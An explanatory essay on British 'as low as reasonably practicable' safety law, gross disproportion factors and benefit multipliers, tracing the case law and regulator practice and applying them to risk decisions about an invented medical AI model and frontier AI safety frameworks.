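# Gross disproportion factors and benefit offsets in deciding which AI risks to accept

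## Two ways of weighing benefit against harm

A disproportion factor is the multiple of a harm's value that a company must be willing to spend to prevent it. If a company values the deaths that a guard rail would prevent at £1 million and uses a factor of 3, it must fit the rail unless the rail costs more than £3 million. The idea comes from British health and safety law, which requires employers to keep a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The nuclear, aerospace and shipping industries have since adopted the ALARP principle (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

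A medicine, a road scheme or an AI model may kill some people and save others, and whoever approves it may require the good to exceed the harm several times over. The required ratio is the benefit multiplier. People confuse it with the disproportion factor because both multiply a harm and favour caution, but the benefit multiplier is used to decide whether an activity should go ahead at all, while the disproportion factor is used to decide how much to spend on making it safer.

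### Expected harm

Both calculations need a figure for the harm. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote the guide *ALARP "at a glance"* mainly for its new staff. The guide distinguishes a hazard from a risk. Water on a staircase is a hazard because someone could slip on it. The risk is the likelihood that someone will slip, together with how badly they would be hurt.

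Analysts usually combine likelihood and severity into one number, the expected harm. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising its own proposals, includes this method. The analyst lists the possible outcomes, multiplies each by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1-in-100 chance each year of a leak that kills 10 people and a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fire that kills 50. The leak contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year and the fire 0.05, for a total of 0.15, or about one death every seven years on average.

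The average conceals the fact that in almost every year nobody at this plant dies, while in a bad year ten or fifty people do. HM Treasury warns that the usual ways of describing uncertainty often fail to capture rare and extreme outcomes. One such measure, the P90 value (the level below which 90% of observations fall), is zero for the plant's yearly deaths. The Treasury also concedes that estimating the probabilities is often difficult and subjective.

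### The value of a prevented fatality

To compare expected deaths with the price of a guard rail, an analyst needs both in the same unit, which in practice is money. The value of a prevented fatality is the sum assigned in official appraisals to reducing many small risks that together would be expected to cause one death. For example, a measure that removes a 1-in-100,000 risk of death for each of 100,000 people prevents one death on average, though nobody could identify the person it saved.

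Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices* gives a figure of £2,411,659 for road deaths in Great Britain, in 2023 prices despite the title. That is about £24 for each of the 100,000 people in the example. The official source is the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018). The department last updated it in November 2026 and planned to revise it again in December, so a real appraisal should use the current value from there.

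Lost earnings are a smaller part of the cost of a death than pain, grief and suffering. In Transport Scotland's breakdown of the casualty costs of a fatal collision, which may involve more than one casualty, pain, grief and suffering account for £1.77 million, lost output for £0.90 million, and medical and ambulance costs for less than £9,000. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives a lower figure for a fatal accident at work, £2,012,000 in 2025 prices, but it covers only costs to individuals, not those to employers or the state.

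The name misleads people. The figure is an average, drawn from representative samples of the population, of what a small change in risk is worth, and HM Treasury insists that it is not the value of a life. The Treasury does not intend it for emergencies or rescues, where the person in danger is known. Leaving the figure out of an appraisal would not avoid putting a value on safety, because it would amount to valuing safety at zero.

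The figure is also the same for a death at 20 as for a death at 90. To distinguish between them, officials use the quality-adjusted life year, which is one year in perfect health or a longer period in worse health. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025) shows that the price varies widely even within one government. The health department uses £70,000 per year of healthy life when it appraises policy, while NICE, which assesses medicines for the National Health Service, generally uses £20,000 to £30,000. A plain count of deaths, like the one in the example below, does not account for any of this.

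### Whether a precaution costs too much

The disproportion factor belongs to what can be called the cost test. With k standing for the factor:

*Adopt the measure unless its cost > k × the expected harm it averts.*

At k = 1 this is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure goes ahead only if its benefits outweigh its costs. HSE contrasts that with ALARP, where the employer must adopt the measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer may therefore have to pay for a measure whose costs exceed its benefits. The gross disproportion test dates from the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*.

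HSE gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people is obviously not. The second case seems easy because it reads as if the explosion would otherwise happen. Suppose instead that the explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and that the £1 million buys equipment that removes this risk entirely for 30 years. The equipment would then avert an expected 0.045 deaths, worth about £108,500 at the road-death value before discounting. The cost is about nine times the benefit, so the company must buy the equipment if the disproportion factor is 10 but may refuse if it is 3.

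HSE gives no value for k in this guide. It says there is no simple formula, and that the disproportion can be greater where the initial risk is larger. Inspectors usually compare what an employer has done with recognised good practice, without doing any arithmetic. Formal cost-benefit analysis is used mainly for high hazards and for new technologies where no good practice exists yet, and even then HSE treats the result as one consideration among several.

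### Whether the benefits justify the harm

The benefit multiplier belongs to the benefit test:

*Accept the activity only if its benefits > k × the expected harm it causes.*

In an invented case, a company wants to deploy an AI model that gives medical advice, among other things. Over a year, the deployment is expected to cause 20 deaths and prevent 150. The ratio of benefit to harm is 150 ÷ 20, or 7.5. With a multiplier of 1, 3 or 5, the model must prevent more than 20, 60 or 100 deaths respectively, and it passes each time. With a multiplier of 10, it must prevent more than 200, so it fails.

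Converting lives into money doesn't change the ratio of benefit to harm. At the road-death value, the harm is about £48 million a year and the benefit about £362 million, so the ratio is still 7.5. The net benefit is also 130 lives a year whatever multiplier anyone chooses. The choice is uncomfortable because an approver who insists on a multiplier of 10 turns down a model that would, on balance, save 130 people a year.

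A deployment can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a safeguard costing £5 million a year would prevent 4 of the 20 deaths. Those four deaths are worth about £9.6 million, so the company must adopt the safeguard at any factor of 1 or more, however easily the deployment passes the benefit test. A company may also have adopted every reasonably practicable precaution and still expect 20 deaths, in which case an approver using a multiplier of 10 would still reject the deployment. HSE observes that the only way to eliminate an activity's risk entirely is to stop the activity, and only the benefit test can lead to that.

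The two tests are hard to separate when a precaution loses lives instead of money. A filter that blocks dangerous answers along with some useful ones might prevent 5 of the 20 deaths and forfeit 12 of the 150 rescues. At a disproportion factor of 1 the company should leave the filter out, because it forfeits more rescues than it prevents deaths. At a factor of 3 the company must install it, because the 5 deaths prevented count as 15, which is more than the 12 rescues forfeited. The filter raises the ratio of benefit to harm from 7.5 to 9.2 but lowers the net number of lives saved from 130 to 123. Anyone who defends a factor above 1 in such a case needs a reason to give more weight to a death the model causes than to one it fails to prevent.

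Another weakness of ratios is that they depend on how effects are recorded. HM Treasury's Green Book defines a benefit-cost ratio as total benefits divided by total costs, and tells officials not to reject a proposal merely because the ratio falls below a fixed value such as two. Part of the reason is that important benefits may have no price. The Treasury also notes that an analyst can often enter the same effect as either a smaller benefit or a larger cost. Suppose the medical model replaces an older service that was itself killing 10 people a year, and that those 10 are among the 150. An analyst who subtracts them from the new model's harm records 140 deaths prevented and 10 caused. The ratio rises to 14 and the model now passes at a multiplier of 10, although nobody's outcome has changed and the net figure is still 130.

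### Individual and societal risk

The figure "twenty expected deaths a year" does not show who dies or whether they die together. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person is killed, while societal risk is the risk of events that kill or harm many people at once. Koessler and colleagues reviewed practice in aviation, nuclear power, shipping and other industries and found that regulators often set separate limits for the two.

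If the 20 deaths are spread evenly across 20 million users, each user runs a one-in-a-million risk a year, which many regulators use as the limit for individual risk. If they are concentrated among 2,000 seriously ill people who rely on the model for dosing advice, each runs a risk of 1 in 100. The total number of deaths is the same, but only the second case would exceed a limit on individual risk.

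The expected harm is also 20 deaths a year if the model kills nobody in most years but has a 1-in-50 chance each year of a failure that kills 1,000 people at once. Limits on societal risk vary far more than limits on individual risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million down to one in a hundred billion. A 1-in-50 chance is 20,000 times the most lenient limit. The benefit test as written above gives 7.5 in every version because it uses only the expected total.

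### Frontier safety frameworks and the unnamed margin

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They add that the frameworks have been a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

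Most of these policies base their thresholds on capabilities. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues distinguish such capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly state how likely and how severe a harm may be. They consider risk thresholds better in principle but, for now, too unreliable to decide anything alone, because there have been few incidents to learn from and the estimates rest largely on modelling and expert judgement. When they wrote in 2024, no developer could have confidently produced a figure as firm as the "20 deaths a year" in the invented example.

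Developers have nonetheless begun to make the comparison in public. In 2018 Google committed to proceeding with AI applications that carried a material risk of harm only where it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", which Koessler and colleagues call a very vague risk threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the aim of ensuring that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs", and commits the company to explaining in regular reports whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. Read literally, Anthropic's aim is a multiplier of 1. Google's "substantially" implies a higher multiplier, which could be 2 or 20.

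The invented deployment goes ahead under some of those readings but not others. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that setting limits in advance guards against this. The same argument applies to k. A developer that first calculates its ratio as 7.5 can then choose a multiplier of 5. Unless the multiplier was recorded beforehand, outsiders cannot tell whether it shaped the decision or was chosen to fit it.

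## The legal test of gross disproportion in Britain

Since at least 1949, when the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board*, British judges have expected whoever creates a danger at work to weigh it in advance.

### Edwards and the two scales

Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery, was walking along an underground roadway when a large mass of material fell from the side and killed him. The wall was hard fireclay with no timber or lining to support it. It contained a hidden "glassy slant", a smooth, slippery material that does not bind to the surrounding rock. This one was a fossilised tree.

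The Coal Mines Act 1911 placed an absolute duty on mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr, an owner could escape civil liability for a breach only by proving that preventing it had not been reasonably practicable.

The Board argued that the wall had seemed strong and that nothing had pointed to a hidden flaw. It said that if this road needed support, so did every road in every mine, which would cost too much. The court rejected the comparison because many roads were secure as they stood, while this one already had timber along half its length. Counting every road overstated the cost, and the Board had not worked out the relevant figure, which was the cost of supporting the roads that needed it.

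Lord Justice Asquith described the exercise as a computation in which the owner places the "quantum of risk" on one scale and the sacrifice needed to avert the risk, "whether in money, time or trouble", on the other. In a 2009 Court of Appeal judgment, Lady Justice Smith took "quantum of risk" to mean the gravity of the possible harm as well as its likelihood, which brings it close to expected harm. Because time and trouble count as sacrifice, a precaution that costs little to buy but halts production for a month involves a large sacrifice.

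The owner escapes liability only if there is a gross disproportion between the risk and the sacrifice needed to avert it, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Asquith gave no number, though regulators later suggested some. His wording suggests a wide gap, since few people would call a risk insignificant just because the precaution cost twice what it was worth.

Asquith also said that the owner must do the computation before the accident, so a fall that had a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening still counts as a 1-in-10,000 risk after it happens. But the owner must prove the disproportion, so an owner with no figures is in a weak position. An AI developer under the same rule could not defend leaving out a safeguard merely by saying that nobody knew how large the risk was.

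Lord Justice Tucker added in the same case that cost should carry less weight when the risk is greater. This fits HSE's view that the disproportion can grow with the risk.

Five years later another rock fall led to the opposite result. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), which the UK Supreme Court later reviewed, a miner died because of a geological flaw called slickenside, which nobody knew how to detect before a fall. The owner could not tell which roofs needed props, so the alternative was to prop them all. Lord Reid found this not reasonably practicable because the danger was very rare, the expense was considerable, though not prohibitive, and props would have given far from complete protection. They might also have made the miners feel safer than they were. Lord Keith doubted that the proportion between risk and sacrifice could settle such cases alone.

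### The 1974 Act and the European challenge

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applied the same qualification to work in general. Section 2(1) requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3(1) imposes a similar duty towards other people the business may put at risk. Breaching either duty is a criminal offence, and under section 40 the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The House of Lords in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan* (1968) had already placed this burden of proof on employers under the older Factories Act.

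The burden is heavy because the Act prescribes a result, not a list of steps. Lord Hope said in *R v Chargot* (2008) that an employer who fails to achieve the result is in breach unless the defence succeeds. He also limited the duty to material risks, excluding "trivial or fanciful" ones. The Act does not define "reasonably practicable", and HSE uses Asquith's sentence as the definition.

The European Commission thought the defence too generous, and in March 2005 it took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice in case C-127/05, *Commission v United Kingdom*. The European directive on safety at work required employers to ensure their workers' safety and, HSE noted, contained no such qualification. The court ruled for the United Kingdom on 14 June 2007. According to the case note *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, it held that the directive stated a general duty of safety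 without specifying any form of liability, and did not require employers to be liable without fault.

The title of HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) overstates that victory. The court found that the Commission had failed to prove its case, which does not amount to endorsing gross disproportion as the right threshold. Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the court, also favoured dismissal but had reservations about the breadth of the British defence. Because of those reservations, McDonald thought in *Being reasonable* that the matter might not be over. ETUI-REHS, a research institute of the European trade unions, objected that the clause left judges to decide how far an employer's duty extended, and that several decisions of the highest courts had departed from the directive.

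### Baker v Quantum Clothing

The word "gross" itself was challenged in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011). Mrs Baker worked from 1971 to 1989 in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory, in noise of about 86 decibels, and lost some of her hearing. A 1972 government code of practice set a limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day, but warned that staying below it would not protect everyone. By one estimate before the courts, 30 years at 85 decibels added about 3.5 decibels to the hearing loss of the worst-affected tenth of workers. The trial judge found that neither cost nor difficulty gave employers a valid reason to withhold ear protectors.

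The risk was real and the precaution was cheap, so Asquith's test seems to weigh heavily against the employers. The Court of Appeal found them liable under the Factories Act from January 1978, and Lady Justice Smith said that excusing them would have required "at least a substantial disproportion".

The UK Supreme Court reversed that decision by three votes to two, mainly on another ground. Lord Mance held that the safety of a workplace must be judged by the knowledge and standards of its time. Mrs Baker's factory was safe by the standard of the 1972 code, so her employer needed no defence and the majority did not have to decide whether ear protectors were reasonably practicable.

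Lord Mance nevertheless called Smith's requirement an "unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires the employer to do only what is reasonably practicable. In *Factory fit*, a commentary for solicitors, O'Leary concluded that the disproportion no longer needs to be gross.

The judgment supports that conclusion only weakly. Lord Mance accepted that the question of what "reasonably practicable" means did not strictly arise, so his remark does not bind later courts. Lord Dyson adopted the two paragraphs before the remark but not the remark, and he endorsed Smith's description of *Edwards* as the classic exposition. Lord Saville agreed with Lord Mance and Lord Dyson in general terms. Lord Kerr, dissenting, said the employer must establish a gross disproportion, and Lord Clarke relied on Lord Kerr's treatment of the defence. HSE still applies the gross disproportion test in its guide, last updated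 in July 2024.

*Baker* probably weakened workers' protection more through its treatment of official standards. Lord Dyson said that if a responsible body has called a level of risk acceptable, that is likely to be "cogent evidence" that an employer can reasonably disregard the risk. He allowed for exceptions, including a code that heavy lobbying has weakened and one that has fallen behind the science. Both exceptions would matter for AI, because developers write their own safety frameworks and a model's abilities can outgrow a standard within months.

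The ruling also made employers liable earlier if they knew more about the risk. Two of the larger employers, Meridian and Pretty Polly, had understood by 1983 that noise below 90 decibels was harming some workers, so they were liable from 1985, while the average employer was not liable until 1990. O'Leary complained that this is harsher on an employer who investigates than on one who does nothing. An AI developer that tests for dangers its rivals ignore could likewise become liable sooner than they do.

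### The American rule

Without any requirement of disproportion, the British test would move towards the rule that the American judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). The case concerned a barge that broke adrift and sank in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

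*B < P × L.*

Hand's rule is the cost test with a disproportion factor of 1. Suppose there is a 1-in-100 chance that a barge will break loose and cause £500,000 of damage, so the expected damage (P × L) is £5,000. Under Hand's rule, the owner need not pay £6,000 for an attendant. With a factor of 3, the owner would have to pay for one costing up to £15,000.

The economic case for Hand's rule is that it minimises the combined cost of accidents and precautions (Simons 2008). Paying £6,000 to avert an expected loss of £5,000 leaves people £1,000 worse off overall. The burden also includes any benefits the precaution would sacrifice, such as the rescues that the filter in the earlier example would prevent.

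English judges often favour requiring precautions even in ordinary negligence cases, where no safety statute applies. Gilles (2002) found in *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* that when judges weigh costs and benefits, they often require a precaution unless its costs are disproportionately greater than its benefits. Some judges don't weigh them at all and simply imagine what a reasonable person would have done.

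In a negligence claim, the injured person normally has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. British safety statutes favour caution in two ways, by applying the disproportion factor and by placing the burden of proof on the defendant. A legislature could adopt either without the other, for instance by making an AI developer prove that a safeguard costs more than it is worth while keeping the factor at 1. However, Lord Dyson doubted that the burden of proof would decide many cases like Mrs Baker's.

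### Three regions of risk

Some risks are too high to justify, whatever it would cost to reduce them, and others are so low that regulators rarely pursue them. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three regions according to a person's chance of being killed in a year. The limits between the regions are guidelines and do not appear in the 1974 Act.

| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | What the regulator expects |
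|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop the activity, save in exceptional circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Adopt each further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk low; regulators do not usually press for more |

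The limit for the public is ten times stricter than the limit for workers. Workers usually know something about the dangers of their job and are paid for doing it, while people who live beside a chemical plant may get little in return for the risk.

The disproportion factor matters mainly in the middle region. Suppose each of a factory's 200 workers runs a 1-in-2,000 risk of being killed in a year, so the expected harm is 0.1 deaths a year. A guard that halved the risk would prevent 0.05 deaths a year, worth about £121,000 at the road-death value used earlier. The company must fit the guard if it costs less than that a year, and a factor of 3 raises the limit to about £362,000.

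If each worker's risk were 1 in 500, the company could not use the guard's price to justify the risk. It would have to bring the risk below 1 in 1,000 or, in all but exceptional cases, stop the work. The value of the factory's output would not normally change this, because HSE rules out activities in the unacceptable region whatever their benefits. No ratio of benefit to harm would be high enough, so a benefit multiplier has no equivalent in that region.

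If the risk were 1 in 2 million, removing it entirely would be worth about £240 a year. Even a factor of 10 would justify spending no more than about £2,400, so the choice of factor would hardly matter. By law, an employer must still take any reasonably practicable precaution when the risk is below 1 in a million.

That continuing duty matters when a product reaches millions of people. If the deaths caused by the medical AI model in the earlier example are spread evenly over its users, each person's risk is on the edge of the broadly acceptable region. HSE's separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once doesn't apply, because these users die one at a time. A regulator that looked only at those limits would see little reason to act, but the cost test would still require the £5 million safeguard.

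## How regulators and industries set the factor

HSE has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is "gross", but it gives its inspectors some rules of thumb, and most of the factors quoted in British industry come from these.

### The Sizewell B figures

The rules of thumb date from the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. The inquiry's report came out in 1987. HSE told the inquiry that a factor of up to 3 would apply to risks to workers. For members of the public, the factor would be 2 if the risk was low and 10 if it was high. At the road-death value used earlier, a company would have to spend up to £7.2 million to prevent one worker's death. To prevent the death of a member of the public, it would have to spend up to £4.8 million if the risk was low and up to £24.1 million if it was high.

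The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees Britain's nuclear sites, still quotes these figures. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, reissued in October 2025, attributes them to John Locke, a former director general of HSE, who "suggested" them at the inquiry. Neither regulator cites a survey, accident record or calculation to support the figures, which look like the judgement of an experienced official.

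The inquiry also led to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), which describes gross disproportion as a multiplier that increases with the risk. HSE noted that neither regulators nor industry had asked the courts to define the multiplier's values, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by "(arbitrary) numbers".

HSE had some evidence for using a larger factor for larger risks. Research on what people will pay for safety suggested that they value a given reduction in risk more when the initial risk is high. But this doesn't show that the factor should start at 2 or reach 10.

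HSE's directorate for major hazards later turned the rules into a sliding scale. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a circular that HSE has since withdrawn, called for a factor of at least 1, and possibly at least 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, rising to at least 10 at the boundary of the unacceptable region. Inspectors used their judgement in between. The directorate suggested 2 for the lower end because the estimates are so rough that a calculated ratio of 2 may not really differ from 1.

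This scale conflicts with what HSE told the inquiry. The directorate instructed inspectors to treat risks to workers and the public the same way, so the factor for a worker whose risk was close to the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would be at least 10. Locke's figure for workers was at most 3, however high the risk. HSE gave no reason for either choice.

### The explosion example

The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), from the files of the United Kingdom Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), is a draft of HSE's advice on checking companies' cost-benefit analyses. In its worked example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, cause major injuries to 40 and cause minor injuries to 200. Analysts put the chance of this at 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 4,000 over the plant's 25-year life. HSE multiplies the value of each kind of harm by that lifetime chance.

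| Harm | Number of people | Value per person | Value if the plant explodes | Value × 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,250,000 | £25,000,000 | £6,250 |
| Major injury | 40 | £140,000 | £5,600,000 | £1,400 |
| Minor injury | 200 | £11,000 | £2,200,000 | £550 |
| Total | | | £32,800,000 | £8,200 |

Removing the risk entirely is therefore worth £8,200. HSE thought a factor above 10 unlikely even for an accident this severe, so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000. It would have to justify using a smaller factor. The company would have to build a £60,000 blast wall at a factor of 10, but not at a factor of 3, which would lower the limit to £24,600.

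The limit depends heavily on the estimated frequency. If the analysts had estimated 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit would have been £820,000. HSE's major hazards directorate accepted that such estimates can be wrong by ten times or more, so an error in the frequency can change the limit more than the choice between a disproportion factor of 2 and one of 10.

HSE presented the example as a coarse screening method and left out discounting, the practice of giving less weight to costs and benefits that arrive later. In a fuller analysis, it wanted companies to discount safety benefits by no more than 1.5% a year and costs by at least 3.5%. The benefits get the lower rate because people value safety more as they become richer. At 1.5%, preventing a death 25 years from now counts about 69% as much as preventing one today, compared with 42% at 3.5%.

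HSE also restricted which costs a company may count. These include installation, training, maintenance, and production lost in a shutdown carried out only to fit the new equipment, but not the price of a luxury version. If lost production makes the measure look too expensive, the company has to show that it would still be too expensive if the equipment were fitted during planned maintenance.

### Nuclear, chemicals and offshore

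ONR treats the test as mainly qualitative. A nuclear operator must explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do so. Like HSE, ONR does not expect a cost-benefit analysis in most cases. When an operator submits one, ONR points its inspectors to Locke's figures. The operator may count the profit it loses while a reactor is shut down, but if the work only lengthens a planned shutdown, it may count only the profit lost during the extra time. Whether the operator can afford the measure is irrelevant, so a struggling operator does not get a lower factor.

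The sliding scale applied to onshore chemical sites, and HSE's circular set no separate scale for offshore platforms. Oil companies had their own limits. *The application of ALARP and Cost benefit Analysis* (Rushton, 2006), an HSE inspector's talk to pipeline operators, described thresholds that BP published in 1994 and later revised. BP considered a measure worthwhile if it cost less than $1 million per life saved and not worthwhile above $10 million, except in extraordinary circumstances. Between those figures, it looked at other considerations. By BP's figures, valves that seal off a pipeline on the seabed cost £80 million per life saved, about 60 times the £1.3 million that Rushton gave as the value of preventing a death.

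Rushton said that the factor rarely exceeds about 30, whereas HSE had written two years earlier that a factor above 10 was unlikely. The valves would fail the test on cost alone at either figure. But the result can depend on how an offshore company counts lost production. Oil left in the field while a crew fits a valve can still be sold later, so HSE lets the company count only the interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs.

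### Pipelines

In the pipeline industry, UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends a factor of 10 to member companies that do not have their own. It values a prevented death at £2.5 million or more, based on adjusting HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million for inflation. Its examples use fictional costs and frequencies to compare three ways of protecting a gas pipeline: patrolling it more often, laying slabs over it and replacing it with thicker pipe.

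| Place and measure | Cost per year | Expected deaths averted per year | Cost per death averted | Ratio to £2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburb, slabs | £3,125 | 0.000364 | £8.6 million | 3.4 |
| Suburb, patrols | £2,700 | 0.000264 | £10.2 million | 4.1 |
| Countryside, slabs | £9,375 | 0.000370 | £25.4 million | 10.1 |
| Countryside, thicker pipe | £25,000 | 0.000401 | £62.3 million | 24.9 |

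UKOPA concludes that the suburban operator has not done enough and must adopt one or both of the first two measures. The rural operator can reject the thicker pipe. Slabs in the countryside are a borderline case, and UKOPA advises the operator to check that all its assumptions err towards safety before rejecting the slabs. The operators could reject all four measures on cost if the factor were 3, but none if it were 30.

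In Ireland, the energy regulator makes the method compulsory. According to UKOPA, a company there can never refuse a measure that costs less than twice its benefit, and it needs a robust justification to refuse one that costs less than ten times its benefit. These two thresholds, 2 and 10, are the ends of Locke's range for the public.

### Rail

Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail Regulation (ORR, now the Office of Rail and Road), inherited HSE's guidance when it took over railway safety in 2006, but later removed the fixed multipliers. Its *Internal guidance on cost benefit analysis (CBA)* (2008) argues that every investment is different and that multiplying the value of a prevented fatality by a fixed number cannot replace professional judgement. When the watchdog Passenger Focus asked ORR what ratio of cost to benefit it would accept, ORR declined to give one.

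RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, takes a similar approach. It multiplies the expected reduction in risk by the value of a prevented fatality, then applies the gross disproportion test. The case against adding an explicit multiplier starts from research for the industry in the 2000s, which concluded that this value was the best available measure of how much safety society wants to buy. If so, an analyst who multiplies it by 10 is overriding the public's preferences.

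RSSB's reasoning also undercuts HSE's sliding scale. During ORR's consultation, RSSB and others asked it to replace a reference to individual risk in the section on benefits with one to collective risk, and ORR removed the reference to individual risk. Individual risk is the total danger that a person faces from the railway, while the legal question concerns the effect of one measure. A barrier can prevent 0.01 deaths a year whether the people it protects were in great danger or very little. HSE could answer that people pay more to reduce a high risk, but that would be a reason to change the value of a prevented fatality, and the factor could stay the same for everyone.

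Railway companies had tried changing the value placed on preventing a death. Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, shows that the industry was using £3.46 million per death prevented for accidents that kill several people and for risks close to intolerable, nearly three times the £1.25 million in HSE's draft checklist.

RSSB still accepts the legal test, so someone has to decide how far a cost must exceed the benefit before it is "gross". In *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), the engineering consultancy Arup reviewed five case studies at Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's track and is the largest company ORR regulates. Arup found that there seemed to be no clear view of which factors were appropriate, except at level crossings. Network Rail has since commissioned a report to make its factors consistent and plans to build the results into a new tool, even though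 ORR dropped the multipliers seventeen years earlier.

Arup also found that the industry disagreed on how to calculate the ratio. RSSB subtracts any savings from the cost of a measure, while Network Rail's tool for level crossings added them to the safety benefits. Suppose a £100,000 barrier saves £30,000 in repairs and has a safety benefit of £10,000. RSSB's method gives £70,000 ÷ £10,000, a ratio of 7. The level-crossing tool gives £100,000 ÷ £40,000, or 2.5. With a factor of 3, Network Rail could refuse the barrier under the first method but would have to build it under the second. HSE and ORR favour RSSB's method because the factor is meant to give extra weight to safety, not to cheaper repairs.

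### Goose's formula

One HSE engineer did try to write the algorithm that his employer lacked. Goose (2006), in *Gross disproportion, step by step*, proposed a formula for chemical sites, speaking for himself and not for HSE:

*factor = (how bad × how risky × how variable) + 3*

Each of the three terms is a base-10 logarithm, which goes up by 1 whenever the underlying number becomes ten times larger:

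- "How bad" is the logarithm of the average number of deaths per accident.
- "How risky" is the logarithm of 100,000 times the expected deaths per year.
- "How variable" is the logarithm of the deaths in the worst accident divided by the deaths in an average one.

Goose raises any term below 1 to 1, so the factor cannot be lower than 4.

One of his examples is a site with two 80-tonne chlorine tanks. An average accident there would kill 2.5 people and the worst would kill 4,515. The expected harm is 0.0066 deaths a year. The terms come to 1, 2.8 and 3.3, which gives a factor of 12.2. A depot for liquefied petroleum gas has an expected harm of 0.052 deaths a year, about eight times as high. Its factor is lower, at 9.7, because the formula gives extra weight to possible catastrophes and the depot's worst accident would kill 148 people.

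That effect is strong for the medical AI model from the earlier example. If the 20 deaths a year happen one at a time, Goose's formula gives a factor of 9.3. If the model instead has a 1-in-50 chance each year of killing 1,000 people at once, which also averages 20 deaths a year, the factor is 21.9. Both results are extrapolations, since Goose designed the formula for sites where the expected harm is a small fraction of one death a year.

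A more basic weakness of the formula is that its result depends on how much of the site the analyst considers. The factor is 12.2 for the whole chlorine site but 4.8 for the pipework at the tank outlet. A company that assessed only the pipework could therefore refuse to fit a new valve there that cost eight times its benefit, but would have to fit it if it assessed the whole site.

The formula also provides no independent support for a limit of about 10. Goose tried three versions. The first, which scored each term as 1, 2 or 3, gave the chlorine tanks a factor of 21. The version he preferred gave them 10.3, but he had scaled it down partly so that fewer cases would exceed 10, in line with existing guidance. He did not claim that any version had an underlying scientific truth, and offered them as a workable method that might start a debate.

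### Cheaper ways to save lives

Economists' main objection to any factor above 1 is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. At UKOPA's limit, a company has to spend £25 million to prevent one death. If a highways authority has road schemes waiting that would each prevent a death for £2.5 million, the same money would prevent ten. For similar reasons, the UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends more consistent values across government, which it expects to increase safety spending in some areas and curb it in others where the benefits do not justify the costs.

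A sliding scale creates the same problem inside a single company. Suppose a company applies a factor of 10 at a dangerous plant and 2 at a safer one. It must spend £24 million to prevent one death at the first plant, but it may refuse to spend £6 million to prevent one at the second, where its limit is £5 million. If there are four such measures at the second plant, the same £24 million could have prevented four deaths there. The scale therefore doesn't minimise deaths, though it can be defended as fairer to the people who face the most danger.

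Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies engineering, made a related complaint and asked ORR to replace "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate". ORR replied that *Edwards* remains the law and that Parliament chose the words "reasonably practicable" in 1974 with that judgment in mind. This legal argument establishes what companies must do, but not whether the rule is a good one.

The objection also assumes that the money would otherwise go to saving lives. A private pipeline operator that avoids spending £20 million on safety will probably use it for shareholders, customers or other investment, and will not give it to a highways authority. The comparison is therefore between preventing one death and £20 million of ordinary spending. Preventing the death may still not be worth the money, but paying for it does not lead to ten other deaths. The objection applies more strongly to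 Network Rail, which is publicly owned and depends heavily on government funding, and to any company that pays for all its safety work from a fixed budget.

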